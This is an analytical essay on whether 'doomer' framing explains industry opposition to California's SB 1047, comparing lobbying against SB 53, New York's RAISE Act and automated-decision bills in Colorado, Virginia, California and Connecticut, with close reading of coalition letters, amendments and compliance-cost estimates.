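The press quoted only short passages from the letters of Y Combinator, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the counts are minimums. Still, reporters would probably have quoted an insult about doomers in a letter from Google, because it would have been news.

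Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, is harder to classify. It told the Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". This is harsher than anything in Andreessen Horowitz's letter, and it shares the main premise of the doomers' critics. But the objection is to the content of the bill, which would have required developers to plan for such threats. Chamber of Progress could have made the same objection if the bill's sponsor had no ties to doomers and nobody had ever called for a pause in AI development.

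### Where the doomer charge appeared

The full "doomer" accusation appeared in commentary. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, says the bill served "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of its co-sponsor. Reason linked the bill to the safety movement's wealthy backers and to the movement's push for a pause. Ball wrote that effective altruists lived in "a kind of doomer echo chamber" and called the combination of their influence and Sacramento's ambitions toxic. He was much friendlier to the safety movement in the newsletter he published after the veto.

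Ball's strongest evidence was about other proposals. The Center for AI Safety had suggested stringent rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. Gladstone AI, which supported the bill, had proposed making it a felony to release open models far smaller than Meta's. An opponent could reasonably fear that SB 1047's sponsors would later ask for more. This is the most defensible form of doomer framing, because it gives a company a reason to care who wrote a bill even if the text looks harmless.

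However, Ball used the charge to explain why Wiener kept supporting the bill, not why companies opposed it. When he described the opposition, he said that researchers found the bill unworkable and investors thought it would harm startups. Reason similarly blamed extinction fears for the legislature's interest in the bill, but none of the five critics it quoted from universities and the technology industry mentioned extinction or effective altruism. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley came closest when he said it "almost seems like science fiction" to see such a bill. He wanted a narrower one about near-term harms.

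All three articles appeared in August 2024, after Google, Meta, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had taken their positions, so the articles can't have caused those positions. The timing doesn't rule out the influence of social media, where Garry Tan had criticized effective altruism by the end of July.

### Whether the letters left the charge to others

Someone who believes industry opposition depended on "doomer" framing can reply that the letters were bound to be polite. A company that wants something from a senator gains nothing by insulting his allies, especially if commentators are already doing it.

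In two cases, a senior person used the "doomer" framing in public, while the organisation's formal objections were about something else. Tan sneered at effective altruists on social media, but his company's letter objected to prison penalties and vague wording. Yann LeCun mocked the bill as a pause, while Meta's letter to Wiener was about open models.

But these groups also appealed to the public. Andreessen Horowitz ran a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged voters to contact their representatives. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports one claim from the site, that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* covers startups, vagueness, perjury and free speech, and doesn't discuss the sponsors' beliefs. If these groups had thought doomer framing was their best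 argument but too rude for a letter to Wiener, they would have had good reason to use it in these public appeals.

Google's formal position is also hard to reconcile with the reply. Google told the Assembly that it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. A company that objected mainly to the bill's authors would be taking a risk with that position, because the legislature might accept the amendments and leave the authors in place. Kohler still counted Google among the opponents in September, so either the amendments did not meet its terms or it had other reasons that it did not disclose.

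Opponents may have avoided insults out of politeness whether or not their opposition depended on "doomer" framing, so the absence of insults alone proves little. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. The company takes catastrophic risk seriously, and the word "doomer" could not have scared it. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that this kind of regulation was coming too early. Anthropic then offered to support the bill in return for changes, including removing the Frontier Model Division. After the August amendments, it wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", Pluribus News reported.

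Most other opponents did not follow. On 23 August, after the main amendments, a coalition of trade groups that included CCIA (2024) sent the Assembly another letter of opposition, acknowledging the changes and arguing that the bill's impact "goes far beyond 'Big Tech'". The framing account predicts that opposition will persist when the duties shrink, but the result here is ambiguous because the amended bill kept the audits, the penalties and the exposure to lawsuits.

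Hendrycks said that venture capitalists would have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". As a co-sponsor he had an interest in saying so, and he may have overstated the point, since their complaints about the content were detailed. For the large developers, though, the claim that they would not have opposed the bill without the "doomer" framing looks wrong. They objected to duties that the bill would have imposed on them, and even the developer that shared the sponsors' fears objected.

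### From nine opponents to more than 150

More evidence supports the claim about strength. In early April, the Judiciary Committee listed 41 supporters and nine opponents, all nine of them trade or business associations. By the end of August, the Senate's tally had more than 150 opponents, over three for every supporter. That implies about 50 supporters, so support had grown a little while opposition had grown more than sixteenfold.

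The sponsors' reputation cannot explain this growth by itself, since the April analysis had already named the Center for AI Safety and quoted its statement on extinction. A new campaign could explain it, because between April and August, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz each organized a letter backed by over a hundred startups. Each signatory of a coalition letter can count as an opponent, so these two investors may account for much of the three-to-one ratio.

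The most alarming line in Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to predict what a customer would do. The fear had some basis, because the bill then required certifications under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. But perjury requires lying, and Wiener called the claim "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". Andreessen Horowitz conceded that a conviction would require wilful conduct, but argued that executives would still have to make risky judgment calls about what to certify. If a founder signed because of a false impression, it was most likely the impression that honest mistakes could lead to prison.

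Two industry critics who spoke to Goldman based their objections on more than rumours about the bill. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentaurus AI, said he had read every version. He objected to the perjury clause and to thresholds that officials could change. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but said the drafters had overlooked models that public bodies and groups of researchers train together. Two people are too few to represent the bill's industry critics, and these two may have been quoted because they were articulate.

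The framing's effect is easier to look for among opponents who would have had nothing to comply with, because cost does not explain their position as easily. The academics do not quite belong to this group, since Li was reportedly building an AI startup, according to Kohler, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who opposed the bill, had co-founded the AI company Databricks. Their arguments were still about research. Li said universities depend on access to open models, and Stoica predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed.

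The bill also had opponents in Congress, who were not AI developers themselves. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that the bill had little evidence behind it, that holding developers liable for other people's uses of their models would hurt open-source development, that the thresholds were arbitrary, and that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. She also thought the bill addressed "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks" and neglected problems such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses.

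From the New World quoted Lofgren's first four points and then offered to "make it explicit", presenting the charge about doomer billionaires as something she had implied. Lofgren had not made that charge. Her scepticism about hypothetical risks may partly reflect a feeling that the people raising them were cranks, but a legislator who wants evidence before regulating could hold the same view without ever having heard of effective altruism.

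The evidence is weaker for Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna. Ball names both as opponents and Reason names Khanna, but neither article attributes to them any remark about extinction or the sponsors, although such a remark would have suited both articles. Pelosi's motives are also harder to judge because she held San Francisco's seat in Congress, and Ball mentions that Wiener wanted to represent the city there.

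Nobody in this group is on record as having joined because of who sponsored the bill. Tan comes closest, and his company had a financial interest in AI, including a stake in OpenAI. The framing may still have made some signatories angrier or quicker to sign, but that effect would be modest and very hard to separate from the effect of two rich, well-connected investors contacting the startups they funded.

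### What legislators cut and what they kept

The amendments show which complaints the legislature acted on. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page lists five amended versions between early June and late August. The June changes included stronger whistleblower protections, which the Assembly's privacy committee had recommended. The August changes mostly weakened the bill, and several match points in Andreessen Horowitz's letter.

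| Complaint on 2 August | Final text |
|---|---|
| Executives certify risks under penalty of perjury | Executives sign a statement, with no perjury clause |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety has no clear meaning | Developers must take "reasonable care" |
| The shutdown duty reaches models that a developer doesn't control | It reaches only models the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned models count whatever they cost | They count only above $10 million |
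| Rivals could obtain safety documents through public records requests | The documents are exempt from such requests |
| A state office can move the thresholds at will | An agency sets the computing thresholds and a nine-member board must approve them; the $100 million minimum stays |
| The attorney general can seek penalties of 10 and 30 per cent | Kept |
| Developers must hire outside auditors | Kept |

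A match between the firm's letter and a change to the bill doesn't prove that the letter caused the change, because Anthropic and others had asked for some of the same things. From the New World admitted that the bill had improved, but complained that the Frontier Model Division had survived as the "Board of Frontier Models". That complaint is only partly fair, because the attorney general took over receiving developers' statements and enforcing the rules.

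Legislators reduced SB 1047's liability and paperwork but kept its provisions on catastrophic harm. The clause on models that commit serious crimes with little human oversight was in the March draft and is still in the final text. If legislators had come to see the bill as a doomer project, they would probably have cut this clause first, because it is the most science-fictional part. When Chamber of Progress made the "speculative fiction" charge in April, the Judiciary Committee's staff answered that it contradicted the public statements of industry leaders and leading academics, and quoted the extinction warning. At that stage, at least, the association with extinction helped the bill's supporters.

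The legislature then passed the bill, so Newsom was the one official whose decision doomer framing could still have changed. His veto message is the best evidence of whether it did, but he had also spoken about AI regulation earlier in the year. According to The Markup, he said it was important to respond to inventors like Geoffrey Hinton who insist on regulation, and then warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it went too far. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, predicted a veto because the governor regarded the technology industry as "a crown jewel of California's economy". Kovacevich's group had called the bill a science fiction fantasy, but he didn't expect Newsom to reject it on those grounds.

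## Opposition to AI bills with no link to extinction fears

Companies fought automated-decision bills for years, with many of the same objections they raised to SB 1047. Consumer advocates, privacy groups and unions supported these bills, and nobody could plausibly call them a step towards halting AI. The companies' opposition to them makes doomer framing a weaker explanation of what happened to SB 1047.

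### Opposition before the pause letter

Some of this opposition is older than the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) traces industry's warnings about "stifling innovation" to California's Automated Decision Systems Accountability Act of 2021, a bill about assessing algorithmic systems before the government buys them. Oduro says business and technology groups used the same warning against the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, and later against SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

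This baseline rests on little evidence. Oduro, who works on state policy for the research organisation Data & Society, is a critic of the technology lobby, and she doesn't name the groups that opposed the 2021 bill or quote what they wrote. But her account fits what Wiener said about the telephone and cable companies that fought his net neutrality bill years earlier. Both fights came before the pause letter, so neither can have been a reaction to it.

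The evidence is better from 2023 on. In August 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition letter against AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. In that letter, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the coalition objected that the bill covered low-risk uses of the technology, and noted that it had opposed AB 331 in 2023 and AB 2930 in 2024 for the same reason. All three bills were meant to prevent discrimination.

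### Colorado passes a law and then replaces it

Colorado has the longest record of opposition because its bill passed. SB 205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad state AI law in the country. It applied to AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about people's access to jobs, housing, loans, medical care and similar services, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

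Developers of these systems had to give their customers documentation on intended uses, testing, training data and risks. Alston & Bird, another law firm, noted that the documentation had to include the steps developers had taken against discrimination. Businesses that used the systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact. They also had to tell people about decisions the system had influenced and let them challenge the result.

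Polis signed the bill with reservations. According to Simon in *Colorado's AI Act*, he, the attorney general and the law's sponsors published a letter a month later calling for changes to the law. An attempt to amend it failed in the spring of 2025, and Representative Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, filibustered to stop a last-minute delay. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, Polis called a special session, mainly to deal with a $783 million budget shortfall, and also put the AI law on the agenda.

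More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists for SB 4, the session's main AI bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis of state records cited by Simon. Amazon and major health care companies were among those that hired more than one. These figures don't show how many groups opposed the bill, because they may include consumer groups, and many groups in Colorado register as neutral while they negotiate. SB 4 would also have rewritten the 2024 law and dropped some of its duties, so lobbying on it was not simply lobbying against regulation.

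Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, had written the 2024 law, and he wrote SB 4 to replace it with thirteen pages of mostly disclosure rules. Three competing bills would have repealed the law or cut it back much further. By the night of 24 August, leading Democrats were telling colleagues they had the outline of a deal. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement that companies tell rejected applicants which twenty personal characteristics most influenced the decision, and had offered to delay the law by three months.

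The deal collapsed over who would pay when an AI system discriminated. SB 4 would have made the developer and the business using the system jointly and severally liable, which generally means that an injured person can recover the whole amount from either of them. Rodriguez also removed safe harbours that would have protected companies in some circumstances. The industry objected immediately. He withdrew the liability amendment on Monday, too late to save the deal, and then replaced the entire bill with a delay from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The Senate passed that version 32 to 2.

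Both sides attribute this to objections to liability. In The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce says the amendment would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system. Titone told the same outlet that technology companies had called liability "the non-starter", and Rodriguez also blamed the companies' dislike of liability. Titone and Rodriguez were angry and had good reason to look for a worse motive, so their agreement with Furman is stronger evidence than a lobbyist's letter. Some objections came from outside the industry, including from organisations of school boards and school executives, which said they could not afford to comply by February.

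Simon thought the law had survived the lobbying because every core duty was still in place, and wrote that it had "found its footing and refuses to be moved". Oduro, writing the week the session ended, thought the delay gave industry another session to weaken or repeal it, and she turned out to be right.

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI law, claiming that it violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case that month, according to PYMNTS. The Trump administration had also targeted the law, naming it in an executive order on state AI laws. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the law before it took effect.

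*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for privacy and civil rights, lists what the new law removed. Companies no longer have a duty of care to avoid discrimination, and no longer have to run risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments or report to the attorney general. The remaining duties are mostly to notify people. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that a business must tell people before it uses a covered AI system in a decision about them, and must explain the system's role within thirty days if the decision goes against them. People can then correct wrong data and ask a human to reconsider.

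The new law also settled the dispute that had caused the August deal to fail. It makes a developer and a business that uses its system each liable only for their own share of the fault, without joint and several liability.

Industry did not get everything it wanted. Companies can't use contracts to shift their liability for discrimination to others. Goodwin's lawyers think the law may now apply to systems with less influence on a decision than the earlier version required, and note that it drops the old exemptions for banks and credit unions. EPIC complains that many industries remain exempt, and Taft confirms that most duties don't apply to health care providers covered by federal privacy law. The dispute is now over the attorney general's rules. In its *Colorado ADMT Comments*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the state to exclude routine risk-based pricing and fraud detection.

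It is hard to see how "doomer" framing played a part in this case. Companies objected to liability and compliance work, and those are the parts of the law that shrank.

### Virginia, California and Connecticut

Virginia's HB 2094 was a milder version of Colorado's law. Developers of "high-risk" AI would have had to disclose its risks and limitations, and businesses using it would have had to have a risk management policy and take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that fines would have ranged from $1,000 to $10,000.

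Legislators narrowed HB 2094 before passing it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* notes that the bill would not have protected people as employees, and that it covered only systems "specifically intended" to make or substantially influence important decisions. Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia then told a Senate committee that they supported the amended bill. In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), EPIC welcomed the veto of a bill it considered full of loopholes. A simple count of the bill's opponents would therefore include at least one group that wanted a stricter law.

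Most business opponents stayed opposed. In a letter to Governor Glenn Youngkin about Virginia's AI bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that nobody had checked whether the state's existing laws already covered the harms in question. It also worried about the cost of litigation and a patchwork of state rules, and said the bill gave small businesses no relief. The last point was accurate, since the bill exempted certain banks, insurers and health care companies but, according to Davis Polk, had no revenue threshold or exemption for small firms. The bill passed the Senate 21 to 19 and the House 51 to 47, and Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025.

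Two 2025 California bills drew similar opposition. The state's labour federation supported SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney. Its August version would have required employers to give workers 30 days' notice before using AI in decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or firing, and would have allowed workers to appeal. AB 1018, by Bauer-Kahan, would have required testing of automated systems that make important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other services. CalMatters reported that nearly 80 businesses and groups opposed it, including the California Hospital Association and the health care provider Kaiser Permanente. Nearly 100 companies, including the drug makers Pfizer and Genentech and the dating app Bumble, opposed its 2024 predecessor, AB 2930.

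Those opponents had little obvious reason to join a campaign against "doomers", but it is unsurprising that they would oppose rules on how businesses use software to make decisions about people.

The coalition's letter on AB 1018 shows why the opposition was so broad. The bill covered tools that merely "assist" a human decision, so the coalition feared it would apply to appointment calendars, phone menus at medical centres and the algorithms inside MRI machines. Staffing agencies would have had to notify everyone whose résumé appeared in a search, including people who had never applied for anything. Some of these examples look strained, but they show what compliance costs the opponents expected. The coalition wanted legislators to exempt businesses with 100 or fewer employees and to delete the notices, the right to appeal and the outside audits. It also objected to the fines of up to $25,000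 per violation and to the lack of a clear definition of a single violation.

In the same letter, the coalition asked California to override any local rules on the subject because it didn't want to deal with 482 municipalities in 58 counties. Businesses that want Congress to override state laws to avoid a patchwork of rules also want states to override local laws for the same reason. Both positions can be explained without the extinction debate.

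SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying primarily on AI to discipline or fire people, according to *CA Legislature OK’s McNerney’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The bill passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9, according to Law360, but Newsom vetoed it.

One letter from that summer allows a more direct comparison of bills with and without a link to extinction fears. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, wrote to Newsom against five AI bills, including SB 7, AB 1018, and SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. It criticized AB 1018 for vague definitions and SB 53 for a vague definition of "catastrophic risk". It objected to the outside audits in both SB 53 and SB 503, a bill on AI in health care. Some of its arguments appeared only in the part on SB 53: that such an important technology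 should be a federal matter, that the timing and scope of transparency reports created competitive risks, and that cost was an arbitrary measure of computing power. The letter does not mention who sponsored SB 53 or what they believed.

In Connecticut, this kind of opposition failed. The trade group CCIA opposed the state's SB 5 at a committee hearing in March 2026. On 7 May it asked Governor Lamont for a veto, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lamont signed the bill anyway, two years after he had threatened to veto SB 2. Broadband Breakfast calls SB 5 a broad AI law, so it is a less clean comparison than a bill that deals only with automated decisions, but CCIA made the same complaint about it that it makes about state AI laws in general.

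### What two cost estimates assume

Opponents of these bills cited specific costs more often than opponents of SB 1047 did. If cost was their real motive, those costs should be large enough to be worth fighting over.

Published estimates of the cost of Virginia's bill differ about tenfold. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) gives "nearly $30 million" in compliance costs for AI developers and credits the figure to unnamed "industry analysts". Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that his organisation's analysis had found a cost of $290 million. CIO Dive also reports $290 million and dates the analysis to February 2025. The smaller figure is probably the larger one with a misplaced decimal point, which would make it $29 million.

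Neither article explains how Chamber of Progress arrived at $290 million. It may have multiplied two figures. Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion, and an EU-funded study found that compliance makes up 17.22 per cent of the cost of building a regulated AI system, according to ACT (2025), a trade association. Seventeen per cent of $1.71 billion is $291 million. This may be a coincidence. If it isn't, Chamber of Progress counted the sector's whole value as spending on building systems that HB 2094 would have regulated, which would be a large exaggeration for a bill limited to "high-risk" uses.

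The $290 million total can't be converted into a cost per firm without a count of covered firms. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, put the annual cost at $10,000 to $500,000 for small businesses and possibly more than $10 million for large corporations. These figures are hard to reconcile with the total. At $10 million each, three large corporations would account for $30 million, and 29 would account for all $290 million, leaving nothing for the small businesses that the U.S. Chamber was worried about.

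The estimate for SB 7 comes with a much fuller account of its methods. It is from *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025) by Encina Advisors, the consultancy that had warned about companies leaving California over SB 1047. A foundation affiliated with CalChamber commissioned the report, and CalChamber (2025) announced that businesses could face more than $1 billion in new costs. The Consumer Technology Association then repeated the $1 billion figure in its letter to Newsom, describing it as the upper end of an analysis by CalChamber.

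Encina counted the hours that human resources staff would spend on three tasks. It assumed that each full-time employee would cost $242,965 a year, the average pay of a human resources manager plus 30 per cent for benefits. Splitting its total by task gives these amounts:

| Task | Workers counted | Share who act each year | Hours per case | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals over promotions | 3,385,856 | 5% | 6–12 | $123–247 million |
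| Appeals over bonuses | 2,384,848 | 5% | 6–12 | $87–174 million |
| Requests for personal data | 10,748,750 | 2% | 12–24 | $313–627 million |

The total is $524 million to $1.05 billion a year. Encina doesn't say how many firms this covers, but it says businesses with 50 or more employees employ about 10.7 million people, which works out to $49 to $97 per employee. If firms bore the cost in proportion to their size, one with 50 employees would pay about $2,400 to $4,900 a year, and one with 1,000 would pay $49,000 to $97,000. For most employers this would be an annoyance rather than a ruinous expense. It is still enough to make a business association object, since objecting costs its members very little.

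Several assumptions are doubtful:

- The calculation treats every promotion at a firm with 50 or more employees as a decision that involves an automated system.
- The 3.4 million people in the first row are those who *received* a promotion. They have little reason to appeal, while the people who were passed over, who do have a reason, aren't in the count.
- Encina says its totals leave out businesses with fewer than 50 employees, but its count of workers eligible for bonuses starts from statewide figures that include them.
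- It cites no source for the 5 per cent and 2 per cent rates, which it calls conservative.

Other choices lower the estimate. Encina left out appeals against firing or discipline, as well as the cost of the notices themselves and any legal advice. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls estimates of this kind "notoriously unreliable", and they may be too high or too low. When its author asked AI chatbots to estimate the work needed for a California risk assessment rule, two of them estimated 400 to 580 hours in the first year, compared with the official figure of 120. Chatbots are a questionable source on compliance costs, but an official estimate could easily be too low.

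Opponents in California can also use a bill's cost against it. Bills that would cost the state more than $50,000 go to the appropriations committees, which can stop them with little debate. Committee staff put the cost of enforcing SB 7 at $600,000 or more, and warned that AB 1018 could cost state and local agencies and the courts hundreds of millions. McNerney responded to the criticism by promising to remove the appeals process. By Encina's figures, that would have cut the cost to businesses by about 40 per cent.

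### Europe, ideology and "cost drivers"

Opponents of the automated-decision bills also used discrediting labels. In Virginia, their favourite was to call the bill European. *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, warned legislators against copying the "failed European regulatory model". Like the doomer label, this one had some basis. According to Goodwin, Colorado modelled its 2024 law on the European Union's way of sorting AI systems by risk, and HB 2094 resembled Colorado's law. But the firm adds that Colorado took a narrower view of the risks than Europe did.

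It is less clear whether opponents charged that these bills were about "woke AI". In a letter to Youngkin, the R Street Institute quoted Vice President JD Vance's promise that American AI would be "free from ideological bias", and said that HB 2094 ran counter to the administration's objectives. Crenshaw, of the U.S. Chamber, wrote that Colorado's law dealt with "alleged 'algorithmic discrimination' against forms of political expression". Both hinted that rules against discrimination have a political purpose. However, the word "woke" does not appear in the Chamber's own letter to Youngkin or in the Consumer Technology Association's letter to Newsom. The objections in those two letters concern only cost, scope and existing law.

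CalChamber used economic labels for two California AI bills. It marked its letter on AB 1018 "COST DRIVER" and put SB 7 on a list of bills that it said made the state less affordable.

The coalition's letter on AB 1018 warned of "a de-facto restraint on technology under the guise of an impact assessment bill". This comes close to doomer framing, although no doomers were involved. Critics of SB 1047 also said that a modest-looking bill would really hold the technology back. One supporter of bills like AB 1018 did want a narrow ban. Veena Dubal, a critic of workplace AI, told CalMatters she hoped that notices to workers would eventually lead to a ban on algorithms that set pay. But the coalition based its warning on the bill's broad definitions, not on its supporters' hopes.

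Opponents' labels varied with the audience. They cited Europe and Vance to a Republican governor and the cost of living to California's Democrats, but their complaints about liability, scope and paperwork were much the same in both states. This suggests that groups usually decide to oppose a bill first and then pick the label most likely to persuade the officials they are addressing. That is an inference from a handful of letters, and R Street may well have opposed HB 2094 because it sincerely dislikes European regulation. Labels chosen this way can still sway officials, so none of this is evidence against the outcome claim.

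### Many more firms to regulate

The comparison is seriously limited because automated-decision bills apply to far more businesses than frontier bills do. AB 1018 covered companies in every industry, down to those with a single employee. Hospitals and credit unions therefore had their own reasons to fight it, and their opposition can't show how many of SB 1047's opponents would have opposed that bill without doomer framing.

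If anything, the opponent counts are evidence against the cost explanation. SB 1047, which would have regulated a handful of AI developers, had about twice as many opponents as a bill that would have regulated almost every employer in California, which had nearly 80. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the two investors' coalition letters may have inflated SB 1047's. Fear of losing access to open models could also explain part of the difference. But the difference is in the direction the strength claim predicts, and there is no reason in the record of the automated-decision bills to dismiss it.

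Timing is also a problem, because most of the opposition described here came after the pause letter, and the fights of 2025 came after SB 1047. Trade groups that had campaigned against one AI bill in 2024 may have been quicker to campaign against the next, whatever it was about, so some of the hostility to HB 2094 or AB 1018 could be left over from the argument about extinction. The coalition's complaints about AB 331 in 2023 and the opposition to California's 2021 bill count against this, since both came before SB 1047. A fuller record of who fought the 2021 bill, and how hard, would be the best way to settle the question.

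## What happened when safety bills were made less demanding

The automated-decision bills don't show how much the doomer label added to the fight over SB 1047. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are a better test, because their requirements for companies changed during 2025 while their backers stayed much the same. If companies mainly disliked the requirements, their opposition should have grown when legislators added some and shrunk when they removed some.

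### SB 53 before it had safety duties

Senator Wiener's first version of SB 53, in 2025, kept only two parts of SB 1047. It protected whistleblowers at companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power, and it set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. It required no safety plans, incident reports or audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of 8 April, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists no opponents.

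The bill was still clearly linked to fears of catastrophe. It protected employees who reported a "critical risk", defined as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Committee staff wrote of AI's "existential risks". Supporters included Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Two of SB 1047's three co-sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also co-sponsored this bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. If backers like these were enough to provoke the industry, we would expect trade groups to have written to the committee.

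Industry's silence on SB 53 in April doesn't prove that it approved of the bill, since some letters may have arrived too late and a trade group may ignore a bill that it expects to change. But the bill already contained requirements that companies could have opposed. Developers would have had to set up an anonymous reporting channel and send the whistleblower monthly updates. If an employee showed that a disclosure had contributed to their punishment, the company would have had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. The sponsors said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so the extra cost was probably small. Several trade groups attacked the whistleblower rules later in the year, once the bill contained much more, but in April they apparently didn't think those rules were worth a letter.

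### New duties and new opponents

On 8 July Wiener added the safety duties. Developers that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the same threshold as in SB 1047, would have to publish a protocol describing "in specific detail" how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. They would also have to publish a report with each new model and tell the attorney general about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The bill did not forbid them to release a model or require them to build in a way to shut one down.

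Eight days later the bill had six registered opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysis of 16 July. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. CalChamber, CCIA, the technology lobby TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless amended. The bill's author, sponsors and subject were the same as in April, so the new duties are the obvious explanation for the new opponents.

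CalChamber's coalition gave reasons that fit this explanation. It wanted clearer definitions, less detailed disclosure, at least 60 days to fix a violation, and no power for the attorney general to change who the law covered. It compared publishing a developer's cybersecurity practices to a bank putting the location of its security cameras online. It also argued that the bill was too narrow because it left out small developers, who the coalition said can build dangerous models too. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and said the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

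The coalition was probably not trying to portray catastrophic risk as a doomer fantasy, since this argument took the danger seriously in public when the coalition could have mocked it. The argument may still have been tactical, because Newsom had made the same point when he vetoed SB 1047, and a bill that covered startups would have drawn more opposition.

Chamber of Progress stayed closer to its 2024 position. It complained that developers would have to plan for "speculative or unrealistic" misuse scenarios, and it called the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk. It did not mention the sponsors or extinction. It also attacked an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", although Wiener had already replaced that threshold with the 10^26 figure. The group was therefore probably not weighing each version of the bill on its merits, and part of its opposition may have been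 habit.

### The September amendments

SB 53 became stricter at the July hearing and milder later. At the hearing, Wiener agreed to annual outside audits from 2030 and to a scale of fines. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would carry a fine of up to $10,000. A repeated, knowing violation that created a risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would carry a fine of up to $10 million. In return, developers with revenue of $100 million or less would be exempt.

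Amendments on 5 September then removed or softened much of this, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in a second analysis, dated 11 September.

| | March text | July, after the committee's amendments | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Protect whistleblowers | Publish a detailed safety protocol and model reports; report incidents; hire auditors from 2030 | Publish a more general safety framework and model reports; report incidents |
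| Who has the full duties | Developers of models that cost $100 million in computing power | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Risks from a developer's internal use of its models | No duty | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of a model | No duty | Report it | Report it if it causes death or injury |
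| Maximum fine | None | $10 million | $1 million |
| Registered opponents | None | Six, writing before these amendments | Nine |

In July, CalChamber's coalition had asked for several of the changes. The attorney general lost the power to redefine who was covered, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Developers could use the documentation they already published with their models instead of writing a separate report. The bill also no longer penalized false statements that a developer had made reasonably and in good faith.

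The opposition grew at this point, by the committee's count, though it should have shrunk if cost was driving it. The Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Association and a Los Angeles business federation had joined the list, and none of the original six opponents had left.

Delay probably explains some of this. Committee staff warned that groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments were printed only late the week before. The Consumer Technology Association is a likely example, because it wrote to Newsom objecting to SB 53's outside audits, which the September text no longer required.

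CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote a new letter about the September text, so delay can't explain their position. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless he amended it again. Dislike of the bill's backers could explain their continued opposition, but so could ordinary bargaining, since a group that declares itself satisfied before the final vote gives up its chance of further concessions.

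The amendments also made the bill harsher on minor violations. Under the July text, a company that unintentionally published a document late risked a fine of at most $10,000 and had 30 days to correct a first violation. The September text replaced the scale of fines with a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and dropped the grace period. This cut the largest possible fine by 90 per cent but raised the limit for the smallest violations a hundredfold. The coalition complained about "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". A fine that large for a late document would be hard to reconcile with the rule on severity, but the $1 million limit did apply to such errors.

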